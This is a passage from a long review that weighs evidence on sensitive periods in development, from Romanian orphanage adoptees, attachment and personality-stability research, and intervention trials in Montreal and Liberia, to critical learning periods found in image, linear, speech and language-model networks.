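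Mackes and colleagues found that the link with time in an institution held after they allowed for adult height, birth weight, body weight on arrival in Britain and genetic variants associated with brain size. They had no record of what the children had eaten, so they could not rule out an effect of poor diet. One area at the side of the brain was relatively larger in the Romanian adoptees, and those with more tissue there had fewer ADHD symptoms, which suggests that the brain had partly compensated.

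Later help may reduce even the persistent problems. Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, compared adoptees who had received psychological therapy or special support at school by age eleven with those who had not. Those who got help improved more between eleven and adulthood in autism symptoms, attention, behaviour with strangers and IQ, even after adjustment for how long they had been deprived, but their mental health as adults was no better than that of the others.

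These children were not randomly assigned to therapy. Those with more autism symptoms at eleven were more likely to get it (40% did, compared with 14% of the rest), and people with extreme scores tend to move towards the average anyway, so the improvement may be partly due to where the children started. It is still evidence against treating the problems as fixed, because symptoms that could not change would not have improved through either therapy or movement towards the average.

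### Age or length of deprivation?

Timing and dose are hard to separate in these studies because of simple arithmetic. For any child,

age on leaving = age on entry + length of stay

If every child enters an institution at birth, age on leaving and length of stay are the same number, and no statistical method can separate their effects. The adoptees had entered at an average age of 0.34 months, or about ten days, according to Kumsta, Marzi and colleagues (2016), in *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation*. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues and Mackes and colleagues both say that this prevented them from testing for a sensitive period. The Bucharest children had also entered at birth or soon after, and random assignment did not solve the problem, because the group that got families sooner also experienced less deprivation. Pretraining raises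 the same difficulty for language models.

The loss of brain volume grows steadily with the length of deprivation, as a dose effect would. The jump in problems after six months looks more like the end of a sensitive period, but it could also mean that children of any age can tolerate a few months of deprivation and are harmed when it lasts longer.

Dydenkova, McGlone and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of early life experiences on inhibitory control and working memory*, cite earlier work that puts the jump at about 6 months for Romanian children and 18 months for Russian ones, depending on how harsh the institutions were. A biological window should not differ between countries, so this is some evidence that the jump depends on the dose of deprivation.

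Dydenkova and colleagues ran a more direct test in Russia by comparing children who had entered institutions at different ages but stayed for about equally long. They tested 130 children, aged about seven on average, on holding back a response and on working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. Thirty-five had entered an institution at about 7 months on average and stayed for nearly 15 months, and 29 had entered at about four years and stayed for 16 months. The early entrants did worst on both, while the late entrants did not differ reliably from the 66 children who had never lived in an institution. Since the average stays were almost equal, this favours age at entry over length of stay as the explanation.

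However, a group of 29 may be too small to reveal a real difference. The late entrants had lived elsewhere for several years before entry, perhaps often with families that gave them a good start, and their lengths of stay varied greatly. The paper also gives inconsistent ages on entry, with a range of 0 to 39 months for all the children but an average of 49.3 months for the late entrants. The tests measured skills rather than dispositions.

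Experiments on monkeys are more relevant to social behaviour. Nelson and colleagues describe studies in which researchers removed mothers from groups of macaques when their infants were one week, one month or three months old. The earlier the mother was removed, the more disturbed the infant's behaviour became, and many of the abnormalities lasted into adulthood. A few weeks' difference in age had a large effect but changed the total time without a mother very little, so the length of deprivation alone is a poor explanation. Yet in older experiments, infant monkeys raised without their mothers lost many of their problems once they lived with younger companions. The timing of a loss can therefore matter even when later experience can repair much of the damage.

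Studies of stress hormones also suggest that age matters. *The Development of Stress Reactivity and Regulation in Children and Adolescents*, a review by Filetti, Kane-Grade and Gunnar (2023), reports that children who left institutions for families before about age two had a normal cortisol response to stress, while those who left later had a weak one. In adopted children, the weak response persisted through childhood, then moved towards normal during puberty. Researchers measured the same children repeatedly, so differences between early and late leavers cannot explain this change. Filetti and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the stress system adjusts to its surroundings in infancy and again around puberty. If so, this maturational window opens twice, and effects from the first opening need not be permanent.

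These comparisons make it likely that timing plays some part in the effects of early deprivation, but they do not show how large a part. Most of them involve animals, stress hormones or tests of skill. For the Romanian adoptees' persistent social problems, nobody has yet separated the effect of the age at which they were deprived from the effect of how long the deprivation lasted.

### From institutions to ordinary homes

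*Do natural experiments have an important future in the study of mental disorders?* (2019) praises the design of the adoptee study but asks whether its findings apply to milder, more common deprivation. The Romanian institutions were extreme, and by some estimates 40% of the children died each winter. Almost any ordinary home, even an unhappy one, has an adult who talks to the child and comes to know them. Homes differ in the quality of that care, but the institutions hardly provided it.

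Whether the findings apply to milder neglect depends on how harm increases with deprivation. Mild neglect should do a little harm if harm rises in proportion to deprivation, as the loss of brain volume seems to, but it may do none if harm begins only past a threshold. The adoptees who had spent less than six months in an institution were doing about as well as other adopted children, which favours a threshold for most of the problems measured. Nelson and colleagues note that children adopted from institutions in China appear to fare better than those from Eastern Europe, which also suggests that the severity of the conditions matters a great deal.

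The adoptee study also can't show much about differences between ordinary families, because the British homes were too alike and too good for their effects to show up. Finding out whether such differences fix adult character would take studies of children in ordinary homes. Similarly, the experiments on kittens don't show how growing up in a dull room affects eyesight.

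## Does ordinary childhood experience fix adult character?

Some parents are reliably warm, while others are distant or lose their temper without warning. Studies of ordinary families give only modest support to the common belief that such differences in the first few years decide what kind of adult a child becomes, and the comparison between pretraining and childhood depends partly on that belief. Studies of adults also show that character goes on changing well after childhood.

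### Attachment as a lasting template

Attachment theory, which the psychiatrist John Bowlby developed from the 1950s onwards, is the best-known account of how early life could shape character. A baby learns whether its caregiver comes when it is frightened or hurt, and uses this to guess how other people will behave. Researchers usually assess attachment at about twelve months by watching how the child responds when the parent leaves the room for a few minutes and then returns. A securely attached child seeks comfort and soon goes back to playing, while an insecurely attached one avoids the parent or stays upset. Researchers assess adults with interviews or questionnaires about close relationships.

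Attachment researchers disagree about whether these first expectations last. On the prototype view, they persist beneath later experience and influence close relationships for life. On the revisionist view, later experience can replace them. Fraley's *Attachment Stability From Infancy to Adulthood* (2002) expresses both views as mathematical models and compares them with pooled results from studies that followed children over time.

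The models differ in how the correlation between early and later security should change over the years. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same place relative to others, and 0 would mean that security in infancy gave no information about security later. In simplified form, the models are:

revisionist: correlation after *t* years = a^t

prototype: correlation after *t* years = p + (1 − p) × a^t

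Here *a* is how strongly the changeable part of security carries over from one year to the next, and *p* is the share of the differences between people that comes from the lasting template. The table shows the results if *a* is 0.8 and *p* is 0.4.

| Years since infancy | Revisionist model | Prototype model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

Under the revisionist model, the correlation falls towards zero over time, while under the prototype model it never drops below 0.4. The models are hard to tell apart over a year or two, so only studies that last many years can distinguish them.

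Fraley found that security was moderately stable over the first nineteen years of life and that the prototype model fitted the results better than the revisionist model did. A later, larger pool of results, from 127 papers and more than 21,000 attachments to mothers and fathers, is less favourable to the prototype model. The average correlation between assessments, made from half a month to 29 years apart, is 0.39, but there is no significant stability over gaps longer than fifteen years. The revisionist model predicts this, though few studies are that long and a weak remaining link would be easy to miss. Security was also less stable in at-risk families than in middle-class ones, perhaps because the children's circumstances changed more.

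*Attachment security in infancy and early adulthood* followed 50 people for twenty years and looked at the effect of changing circumstances. Eighteen of the mothers reported serious events during that time, such as a parent's psychiatric disorder or abuse by a family member. Eight of their children (44%) had moved to a different attachment category by early adulthood, compared with seven of the other 32 (22%). The study reports this difference as statistically significant, but these counts reach that level only on a one-sided test. On a two-sided test, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The difference is still in the direction Bowlby expected, since he thought attachment could last for decades yet remain open to revision.

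Early attachment also has some connection with adult personality. Young and Simpson (2017) report that people who were securely attached early in life scored higher on certain adult traits, particularly stability, a broad trait that combines being calm, agreeable and dependable. Stability is closer to character than an accent or sharp eyesight is. But most children share genes with the parents who raise them, and parents who were responsive in the first year tend to remain so. Either fact could produce the link even if infancy itself had no lasting effect.

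### The case against infant determinism

The developmental psychologist Jerome Kagan called the belief that experience in the first two years or so sets the course of a life "infant determinism", and criticised it in *Three Seductive Ideas* (1998). In the 1970s he had studied a Guatemalan village where parents kept babies inside dark huts for most of their first year and seldom played with them. The one-year-olds were listless and well behind American babies, yet the village's eleven-year-olds did about as well as American children on some basic tests of perception and memory. Kagan concluded that children could recover from a dull infancy. But he did not follow the same children as they grew up, so he had to assume that the eleven-year-olds had spent their infancy in the same way as the babies he saw.

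In the 1990s, campaigners cited brain science to make a related claim, that parents had until a child's third birthday to provide the right stimulation. John Bruer, who ran an American foundation that funded brain research, disputed this in *The Myth of the First Three Years* (1999). He argued that the proven critical periods, such as those for vision, involve experiences that nearly every child gets, such as seeing shapes and hearing people talk. Campaigners also cited rats whose brains grew more connections in cages with toys and companions. Bruer pointed out that these cages were closer to a rat's natural life than the bare cages used for comparison, and that adult rats' brains responded too. The experiments therefore show that severe lack of stimulation does harm, much as the Romanian studies do, but give no reason to expect extra stimulation to help in an ordinary home.

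Neither book shows that ordinary differences between homes have no effect. Twin studies come closer, finding that growing up in the same home makes adults' personalities only slightly more alike after accounting for shared genes.

The effects of many early programmes also fade. The Perry Preschool Program, which served poor children in Michigan in the 1960s, raised their IQ scores, but the gain disappeared within a few years of their starting school. Even so, as adults they had fewer arrests and higher earnings than the comparison group. Algan, Beasley and colleagues (2022) cite evidence that much of the benefit of such programmes comes from skills that neither IQ tests nor school grades measure. A programme's effects may therefore appear to fade only because researchers measured the wrong thing. In other cases, researchers haven't followed the children for long enough to know whether the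 effects last. Of 213 school programmes that taught emotional and social skills, only 15% had any follow-up beyond six months.

### Programmes that changed how children behave

Two experiments with primary-school children looked for lasting changes in how the children treated other people. In Germany, Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2017), in *The Formation of Prosociality*, studied prosociality, the tendency to help, trust and consider others. Children from poorer families scored lower than those from richer ones, and scores were also related to mothers' attitudes and how much time they spent in close contact with their children. Such links could have many causes, so the researchers randomly chose some children to have a mentor for one year.

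The children with mentors became more prosocial than those without. According to Kosse and colleagues, the effect persisted at a two-year follow-up and was large enough to close the gap between poorer and richer children. A statistical analysis in the journal version, *The Formation of Prosociality* (2020), suggests that the children responded to having a considerate role model and to intense social contact. A single year of contact, well after infancy, made the difference. But the follow-up covered only two years, and the participants were still children when it ended.

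The second experiment began in Montreal in 1984 and has run much longer. Kindergarten teachers at 53 schools in poor areas rated how often each boy fought, defied adults or could not sit still. The researchers took the 250 most disruptive boys, about a quarter of those in the study, and randomly chose 69 of them to be offered a training programme between the ages of seven and nine. The other 181 had only the usual school services.

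The training took place once a week in groups of four to seven, each with one or two of the disruptive boys and the rest boys whom teachers had picked for being kind and cooperative. The first year's nine sessions covered social skills, such as inviting another child to play or giving a compliment. The second year's ten sessions covered self-control. In one, the adult acted out being the first player caught in a game of tag. He noticed that his fists were clenched, worked out why he was angry, counted to ten and then praised himself for staying calm. The boys practised similar scenes and had homework. Each session lasted 45 minutes, so the whole course took about fourteen hours. Teachers and parents also received some training, but Algan and colleagues doubt that it mattered much, because only half the teachers agreed to take part and the parents' behaviour did not change.

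The table shows, in standard deviations, how the trained boys differed from the untrained disruptive boys in adolescence. The boys and their teachers both provided ratings. "Trust" covers trust in strangers, teachers and the police, and whether a boy assumes that someone who bumps into him did it on purpose.

| Measure | Ages 10 to 13 | Ages 14 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of aggression | +0.15 | +0.19 |
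| Trust | +0.16 | +0.18 |
| Control of attention | +0.16 | +0.04 |
| Altruism | −0.11 | −0.04 |

The effects on aggression and trust therefore lasted at least five to eight years after the training ended. The effect on attention faded, and the training never made the boys more altruistic. In late adolescence, the gain in control of aggression equaled 70% of the gap between the untrained disruptive boys and the boys who had never been disruptive. This share had been 37% a few years earlier, but much of the increase came from the gap shrinking from 0.41 to 0.27 as the untrained boys grew more like their classmates.

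By adulthood the differences were easier to see. Among the trained boys, 45% finished secondary school, compared with 31% of the untrained. Tax records up to age 39 show that the trained boys earned about 20% more from work and were more likely to marry (32% compared with 18%). They also committed about half as many crimes by age 24 (an average of 1.13 compared with 2.15), but with so few boys a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The small sample also makes the trial's other results uncertain to some degree. With 69 boys trained, the plausible range for the late effect on aggression runs from almost nothing to about 0.37.

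Help in childhood can also do lasting harm. In the older Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, at-risk boys received tutoring, medical care and activities such as scouting, and by age thirty participants had worse records of juvenile crime than non-participants. Algan and colleagues suggest that grouping troubled boys together may have led them to encourage one another's bad behaviour, or that the boys may have come to depend on their counsellors and struggled when the programme stopped.

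The German and Montreal trials show that experience at primary school can have lasting effects on trust and aggression. Neither team gave the same help to older people, so the trials do not show that primary school is a better time for it than any other. Algan and colleagues read their results, together with trials in teenagers and young men, as a sign that such skills can be changed over a wider range of ages than researchers used to think.

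### Do people keep their place relative to others?

Another approach is to measure personality repeatedly and see when it settles. Psychologists call the degree to which people keep their place relative to others rank-order stability. If everyone in a school class became calmer by the same amount, the average would change but rank-order stability would be perfect, because the pupils would stay in the same order from most to least anxious.

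Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, pooled 3,217 correlations from 152 studies that had measured people's traits twice, and adjusted them all to a gap of 6.7 years between measurements. The last column of the table converts each correlation into a percentage, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. This is the chance that, of any two people, the one who scores higher on a trait today will still score higher 6.7 years later. A correlation of zero would give 50%.

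| Stage of life | Correlation over 6.7 years | Chance that the order of two people stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood | 0.31 | 60% |
| College years | 0.54 | 68% |
| Age 30 | 0.64 | 72% |
| Ages 50 to 70 | about 0.74 | 77% |

How a child's personality compares with other children's at five is a poor guide to how it compares at twelve. If the first years fixed character, these rankings should stay the same from then on. Some of the change may come from measurement, since a small child's personality is harder to rate than an adult's and rating errors lower the correlation.

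In more recent data, personality stability levels off earlier than Roberts and DelVecchio found. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022) pooled studies published since 2005, and its analysis of rank-order stability covered 189 samples and 178,503 people. Stability rose through early life and levelled off in young adulthood, with little evidence of any increase after 25. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five Across the Life Span*, found that stability falls again in old age, and that changes in health account for the fall. Studies that lose track of their sickest participants can miss this decline.

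A plateau at 25 could mark the end of a maturational window, but other causes would produce the same pattern. Fraley and Roberts (2005) modelled continuity mathematically as the product of several processes. Some influences, such as genes, stay constant throughout life. People and their surroundings also shape each other. A sociable woman, for example, makes sociable friends, who give her more reasons to go out. Young adults choose their own work, partners and friends for the first time, and tend to choose ones that suit the character they already have. Stability could therefore rise in the twenties because people's traits had become entrenched and their surroundings steadier, even if they remained just as able to change.

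Personality also changes after adolescence. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared the answers 1,795 Americans gave to personality questions in high school with their answers fifty years later. Depending on the trait, between 20% and 60% of them had changed by more than measurement error would explain. Much of this change is in the same direction for most people, who on average become more mature as they age. *Personality Stability and Change* found that emotional stability (being calm and not easily upset) keeps rising throughout life, by more than earlier reviews had estimated.

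*Life events and personality change*, a review of 44 studies with 121,187 people, found that particular events have reliable but fairly small effects on personality. The effects were larger and more consistent for events at work than for events in love, and the strongest came from graduation, a first job, a new relationship, marriage and divorce. Most of these events happen in early adulthood, at about the age when people's traits, relative to other people's, are becoming stable.

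### Political attitudes and the impressionable years

Research on political attitudes puts the time of greatest openness in late adolescence and early adulthood, long after infancy. According to the impressionable years hypothesis, people change their political attitudes readily until about 25, after which their openness drops sharply and stays low. A rival hypothesis is that people become steadily more resistant to change throughout life.

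In 1989 the psychologists Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin tested both hypotheses using American surveys in which the same voters answered questions about politics several times between the 1950s and 1980. An unreliable answer can look like a change of mind, so they used a statistical model to separate the two. Attitudes were least stable among the youngest adults and did not become steadily more stable after that, which supported the impressionable years hypothesis. The oldest group, aged 66 to 83, gave less consistent answers, but this was due to error in their answers and not a change in attitude.

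A study by the social psychologist Theodore Newcomb shows that attitudes formed at this age can last. In the 1930s he studied students at Bennington College, a new women's college in Vermont. Most came from conservative families, but their teachers were mostly liberal, and many of the students became more liberal during their time there. Researchers who traced them in the 1960s and again in the 1980s found that most had kept their new views. At least on politics, about four years at college had more influence than eighteen years with their parents, contrary to what the prototype view of character would suggest.

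Newcomb attributed much of this persistence to the women's tendency to marry men and make friends who shared their new opinions, which continued to support what they had learned in college. The study therefore cannot show whether the women's attitudes had become resistant to change or had simply met few challenges.

The economists Paola Giuliano and Antonio Spilimbergo studied the same years by matching Americans' answers in a long-running national survey with economic conditions in the region where each person lived at 18 to 25. People who had lived through a recession at that age were more likely to believe that success depends on luck rather than effort, and to want the government to redistribute income, and these beliefs lasted. People don't choose when they are born, so this is better evidence of cause than a comparison between, say, graduates and non-graduates. But a recession at twenty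 can leave someone with a worse job for years, so the beliefs may reflect hardship that continued after the recession ended.

Voting and opinions about luck are different from traits such as honesty or cruelty, but they are the only dispositions in this section for which researchers have compared openness to change across the whole of adult life. People are most open to change at around twenty, so if attitudes have a sensitive period, it comes after childhood.

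### Changing adults on purpose

*A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention (2017)* pooled 207 studies that measured people's traits before and after treatment, most often psychotherapy. Traits changed by about 0.37 standard deviations over an average of 24 weeks, mostly in emotional stability, though psychologists had long doubted that treatment could change an adult's personality rather than just relieve symptoms. The kind of therapy made little difference. People with anxiety disorders changed most, and people in treatment for drug or alcohol problems changed least.

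Many of these studies had no untreated group, so some of the patients might have improved anyway. But the review found similar gains in the controlled experiments, and the gains persisted at follow-up after treatment. Emotional stability is also the trait most likely to rise simply because someone feels better, and there is less evidence on whether therapy can make a dishonest or aggressive person behave differently.

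A trial in Liberia tested that on men few people would expect to change. In *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years*, Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues (2023) followed 999 men in Monrovia, the capital. The men were 25 years old on average and actively involved in crime, including drug dealing, pickpocketing and armed robbery. About a third had fought in the country's civil wars. Separate public draws decided which men were offered therapy and which received $200 in cash, so some got both, some got one and some got neither.

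The therapy used methods from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice the automatic thoughts that lead them into trouble and to practise responding differently. Groups of twenty met three times a week for eight weeks, for three or four hours at a time. On the days between, the leaders visited the men at home or at work. Most of the leaders had once been fighters or criminals themselves. They taught the men to plan ahead, control anger and think of themselves as ordinary members of society, and had them practise in role-play and then in real situations.

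The researchers combined seven kinds of behaviour, including theft, drug selling, fighting and carrying a weapon, into one score. The table shows how much lower, in standard deviations, each group's score was than that of the men who received neither therapy nor cash.

| Group | After one month | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy only | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Therapy and cash | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
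| Cash only | 0.08 | 0.13 higher | 0.08 |

After one year, the effect of therapy alone seemed to have mostly worn off. The same thing had happened in a large trial among high-school students in Chicago, where arrests fell by about half while the students were attending group sessions, but the effect shrank soon after the sessions ended. After ten years, however, the men who had received therapy, with or without cash, reported about half as many thefts and robberies as the untreated men. When Blattman and colleagues asked scholars who had cited their early results to predict the ten-year outcome, almost all of the thirty who replied expected therapy alone to have no effect.

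The ten-year effect of therapy alone is less certain than that of therapy and cash. It falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and that result depends on the details of the analysis. The apparent recovery from 0.08 to 0.20 could also be due to chance, since the difference is not significant.

All the measurements come from what the men told interviewers, and men who had been taught not to steal might be more reluctant to admit stealing. Blattman and colleagues checked this during the one-year survey. Local researchers spent several days getting to know 240 of the men, then judged whether each had recently stolen, gambled, used marijuana or been homeless. Their judgments matched the men's answers about 80% of the time, and treated men were no more likely than others to have hidden something. Nobody repeated the check at ten years. By then 103 of the 999 men had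 died, and neither treatment had reduced the risk of death.

Nearly all the benefit went to the quarter of men who had reported the most crime and violence at the start. At ten years, therapy alone had lowered their score by 0.91 standard deviations, and therapy with cash had lowered it by 1.25. The effect on the other three-quarters was close to zero. Entrenchment alone would predict the opposite, because the most entrenched characters should be the hardest to change, but the men who had committed the most crimes also had the most room to improve.

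The men changed more in behaviour than in outlook. After ten years, those who had received therapy and cash were more patient, including in games played for real money, and had better mental health. But the trial found no clear change in their identity and values, which it measured by their attitudes to crime, whether they took part in group activities and whether they dressed like other people. The researchers found these hard to measure, so a real change may have gone undetected. A man may also stop robbing people because he has learned to think ahead, without changing how he feels about robbery.

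The cash probably helped by giving the men time to practise their new habits. Most of them started small businesses with it, but nearly all the gains in income had gone within a year. Blattman and colleagues suggest that the money let them eat, dress decently and stay off the street for a few months while the habits took hold. This would explain why the effect of therapy with cash was still present after a year, when the effect of therapy alone seemed to fade. The boys in the Montreal trial had a similar advantage without payment, because they went back to class each week and their teachers and parents knew which skill to praise.

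The Liberian men had at least 72 hours of group sessions, plus the visits, while the Montreal boys had about fourteen hours. Both trials produced differences of about a fifth of a standard deviation many years later. Adults may therefore need more help than children for the same result, though the men had far more serious problems than the boys and the two scores measure different things. No trial has tested how much age matters by giving the same programme, for the same number of hours, to children and adults with similar problems. The human evidence so far suggests that character is harder to change once it has formed, especially when nothing in a person's daily life supports the new behaviour, but not that it is too late to try, even with men in their twenties who rob people for a living.

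## Do artificial neural networks have sensitive periods?

Researchers can compare early and late lessons in an artificial neural network, a comparison that is missing for people. They can put a lesson of the same length anywhere in training and repeat the experiment from the start as often as they like. A network also has no inhibitory cells or myelin to close a sensitive period on a biological timetable. If early experience has lasting effects on a network, the cause must be either the learning process itself or a setting that the researchers chose, such as a falling learning rate.

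### Blurred pictures

A deep network processes its input in layers, each of which works on the output of the layer below. In a network that recognises pictures, the lower layers typically respond to edges and textures and the upper layers to whole objects. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, imitated a cataract by blurring the pictures such networks saw early in training. They trained the networks to sort small photographs, 32 pixels on each side, into ten kinds of object. They blurred each photograph by shrinking it to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging it again. The length of this blurred stage varied, but every network then trained on clear photographs for another 160 epochs (passes through all the training pictures).

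Networks first trained on blurred pictures recovered if the blur ended early. If it lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, they made up to three times as many errors as a network trained only on clear pictures, and further training did not repair the damage.

In this design, a longer period of blur also ends later, so the effects of duration and timing can't be separated. The studies of Romanian institutions have the same problem. Achille and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different points, as in the macaque experiments. The blur did the most harm when it began at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none once accuracy had levelled off. Since the blur lasted equally long each time, the difference must come from timing.

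The kind of early experience mattered as well:

| Fault in the early training | Lasting harm |
|---|---|
| Blurred pictures | Severe |
| Random noise in place of pictures | Milder |
| Pictures upside down | Almost none |
| Labels swapped between the kinds of object | Almost none |

An upside-down photograph has the same fine detail as an upright one, so the lower layers still learn to detect edges and textures, and only the upper layers have to change how they use them. Swapped labels affect only the last step. Blur removes the detail, so the lower layers never learn to detect it. Noise does less harm than blur, even though it contains no information about objects. Achille and colleagues explain that a network has nothing to learn from noise, whereas from blurred pictures it wrongly learns that there is no fine detail to look for. They compare the network trained on noise to animals raised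 in darkness, whose sensitive period lasts longer.

To see what had changed inside the network, they measured how strongly its output depended on its weights. The measure, called Fisher information, comes to this:

connection strength = the average, over pictures, of the squared slopes of log *p*, added up over all the weights

Here *p* is the probability the network gives to a label, and the labels are drawn at random from the network's own predictions. If the total is small, small changes to the weights have little effect on what the network does. The total rose steeply in the first epochs and then fell, even though accuracy kept improving slightly. Sensitivity to blur followed nearly the same curve.

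Without blur, the strongest connections were in the middle layers. Early blur shifted the strength to the upper layers. If the blur ended soon enough, much of that strength moved back to the middle layers, but after a long spell of blur the pattern didn't change back. The match between the two curves is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the loss of flexible connections closes the period. The shift between layers does show that early training changed the network's internal organisation as well as its score.

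In the main experiment the learning rate fell by 3% every epoch, so by epoch 100 it was about 5% of its starting value. This schedule built in a maturational window that could have explained the whole result. Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate and still found a critical period, though it lasted longer. They also found one in other types of network, including one that classified handwritten digits. The impairment was greater in networks with more layers.

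### A race between two pathways

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, looked for the simplest system that has critical learning periods. In a linear network, each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A stack of such layers can compute only what a single layer can, so depth affects only how the network learns. Kleinman and colleagues gave their network two separate pathways, like two eyes, and added the pathways' outputs.

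Take one feature of the input, which the network should learn to pass on with strength *S*. Suppose that a pathway has *D* layers and that its weight for this feature is *w* in each of them. The pathway then contributes *w* multiplied by itself *D* times, and the usual training rule gives

growth of each weight = (*S* − contribution of A − contribution of B) × *w*^(*D* − 1)

The part in brackets is the remaining error, which is the same for both pathways, but the other part differs. If A's weights are 1 and B's are 0.5, the weights of both grow equally fast with one layer, but A's grow twice as fast with two layers and eight times as fast with four. A small head start therefore soon becomes a large one in a deep network. Once A has learned the whole feature, the error is zero, so B's weights stop changing even though B could still learn.

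Kleinman and colleagues then stopped pathway B from learning for 15 epochs. When they did this at the start of training, A ended up with most of the feature, and the imbalance was greater in deeper networks. Stopping B at epoch 100 made almost no difference, because the two pathways had already divided the feature between them. In a four-layer network with several features to learn, A learned every feature if B was interrupted for longer at the start. The same interruption midway affected only the features the network had not yet learned. The learning rate was constant throughout.

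Kleinman and colleagues also simulated a 1972 experiment in which an animal had one eye closed and a small part of the other eye's retina damaged. The closed eye later took over only the part of the scene that the damaged patch could no longer supply. In the simulation, they blocked pathway B and permanently removed one feature from pathway A. When they unblocked B, it learned that feature and none of the others. This is good evidence that B had lost a competition with A, as a kitten's closed eye does with its open one, and had not lost its plasticity.

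In these simulations the network as a whole still gave the right answers, and only the division of labour changed. To study lasting errors, Kleinman and colleagues used a different task, filling in the gaps in a table. An online film service does this when it predicts how people would rate films they haven't seen, which is possible because tastes follow a limited number of patterns. The tables in the study had 10,000 entries, of which the network usually saw 2,000. The final table had five underlying patterns.

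Networks that had first trained for a long time on a table with ten patterns did worse on the final table, and again the harm grew with depth. Single-layer networks showed no harm, and neither did a three-layer network whose first table had only two patterns. The harm also disappeared when Kleinman and colleagues showed the networks 3,000 or 4,000 entries of the tables. With few entries, many completions fit the data, and the network settles on one that suits what it learned before. With more entries, the data rule out the wrong completions, so the starting point no longer affects the result.

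Early learning therefore lasted only where the later data did not fully determine what the network learned. At least in these very simple networks, the amount of later training mattered as much as the timing of the early training. This is relevant to language models because they are fine-tuned on much less data than they are pretrained on.

### A forgotten first language

Children adopted from abroad usually lose their first language completely and catch up with their classmates in the new one within a few years. As adults they have no conscious memory of the old language, but it has left traces. In people born in Chinese-speaking homes and adopted into French-speaking ones, brain responses to Mandarin resemble those of Mandarin speakers more than those of other French speakers. Adults adopted from Korea to Sweden and the Netherlands relearn the sounds of Korean faster than people who never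 heard it. The advantage seems to be limited to sounds, since the Swedish adoptees did worse than other Swedish speakers on Korean grammar.

Scientists usually attribute such traces to a biological window. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, asked whether ordinary learning could produce them. They trained speech-recognition models with 109 million weights each, using about 1,000 hours of speech in each of French, English and German. Each model learned one language to a basic level (the German models got about 14% of words wrong), then switched abruptly to another, with no further exposure to the first.

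The models that moved from German to French soon lost their German. Within 4,000 weight updates, their accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German sentence had fallen to 25.9%. They scored 25.4% when the audio was scrambled, so by then the recordings were giving them almost no help. Judged by accuracy alone, learning German first did not harm their French, which ended up as good as that of models trained only on French (93.6% against 93.7%).

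Plantinga and colleagues then taught German again to the models that had switched from it to French. These models reached 70% accuracy in 14% fewer steps than models that had learned only French. They also needed 13% fewer steps than models that had switched from English to French, so the advantage came from the earlier German training and not simply from having learned a language before French.

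To find where the traces of German were, the researchers played 500 German recordings to each model and recorded which ones each layer treated as similar. In the lowest four of the twelve layers that process sound, the adopted models remained more like German-only models than French-only models were. These layers handle the raw sound before the model has sorted it into vowels and consonants. The similarity shrank at first, then levelled off, and it remained after French training equivalent to thousands of hours of listening. The other eight layers had almost no trace of German.

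The similarity could have been a leftover that had no effect on learning German, so Plantinga and colleagues swapped layers between adopted and French-only models, gave them some French training so the swapped layers would work together, and taught them German again. Swapping the lowest layers reduced the adopted models' advantage the most. They describe the advantage in one place as disappearing and in another as losing a significant fraction, so the exact share is unclear, but the lowest layers evidently accounted for much of it.

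They deliberately kept the learning rate from falling, which slightly reduced accuracy. If it had dropped, the French training might have been too weak to erase the German, and the remaining traces would not have been evidence about learning in general. The rate rose over the first 12,000 updates and then stayed level. The switch to French came no later than update 8,400, so the models learned German at lower rates than they later reached in French, whereas a maturational window would require higher rates early and lower rates later.

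Entrenchment explains well where the traces are. The upper layers all depend on the lowest layers, so a large change to the lowest layers would disrupt the rest of the network, and it is easier to adapt the old sound detectors to French than to replace them. Little depends on the top layers, so training can rewrite them without much disruption. The same reasoning explains why, in the photograph experiments, blur did lasting damage and swapped labels did not.

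However, an important limitation of the experiment is that every model was trained on the lost language first. A model that spent the same time on German in the middle of its French training might relearn German just as quickly, because people generally relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. One result suggests that the amount of first-language training was not the only factor. Across the language pairs, the traces were largest after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates in the first language and slightly smaller after 8,400, although in one pair they kept growing.

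Plantinga and colleagues propose that anyone who attributes a lasting effect of early experience to maturation should first show that it is larger than learning alone would produce. They do not claim to have ruled out biological causes, and the results for late learners of British Sign Language are still evidence for a biological sensitive period.

Other speech models have shown no such effects. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, trained models on untranscribed recordings of adults talking to children, and varied when training on the second language began and when training on the first stopped. People typically find a second language harder the later they start it, and keep their first language better the longer they have used it. The models showed neither pattern clearly. Those that started the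 second language later tended to be better at telling its sounds apart, and those that stayed with the first language longer forgot more of it. Networks can therefore have sensitive periods under some conditions, but training a network on one thing after another does not always produce them.

### Order and amount in language models

*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) uses the term primacy bias for lasting harm that early data do to later learning. The study trained language models with about 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. In the first half of training, some models trained on English and others on computer code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, every model trained on three parts English to one part of the other material. At all three sizes, the models that had not started with English were worse at predicting English at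 the end.

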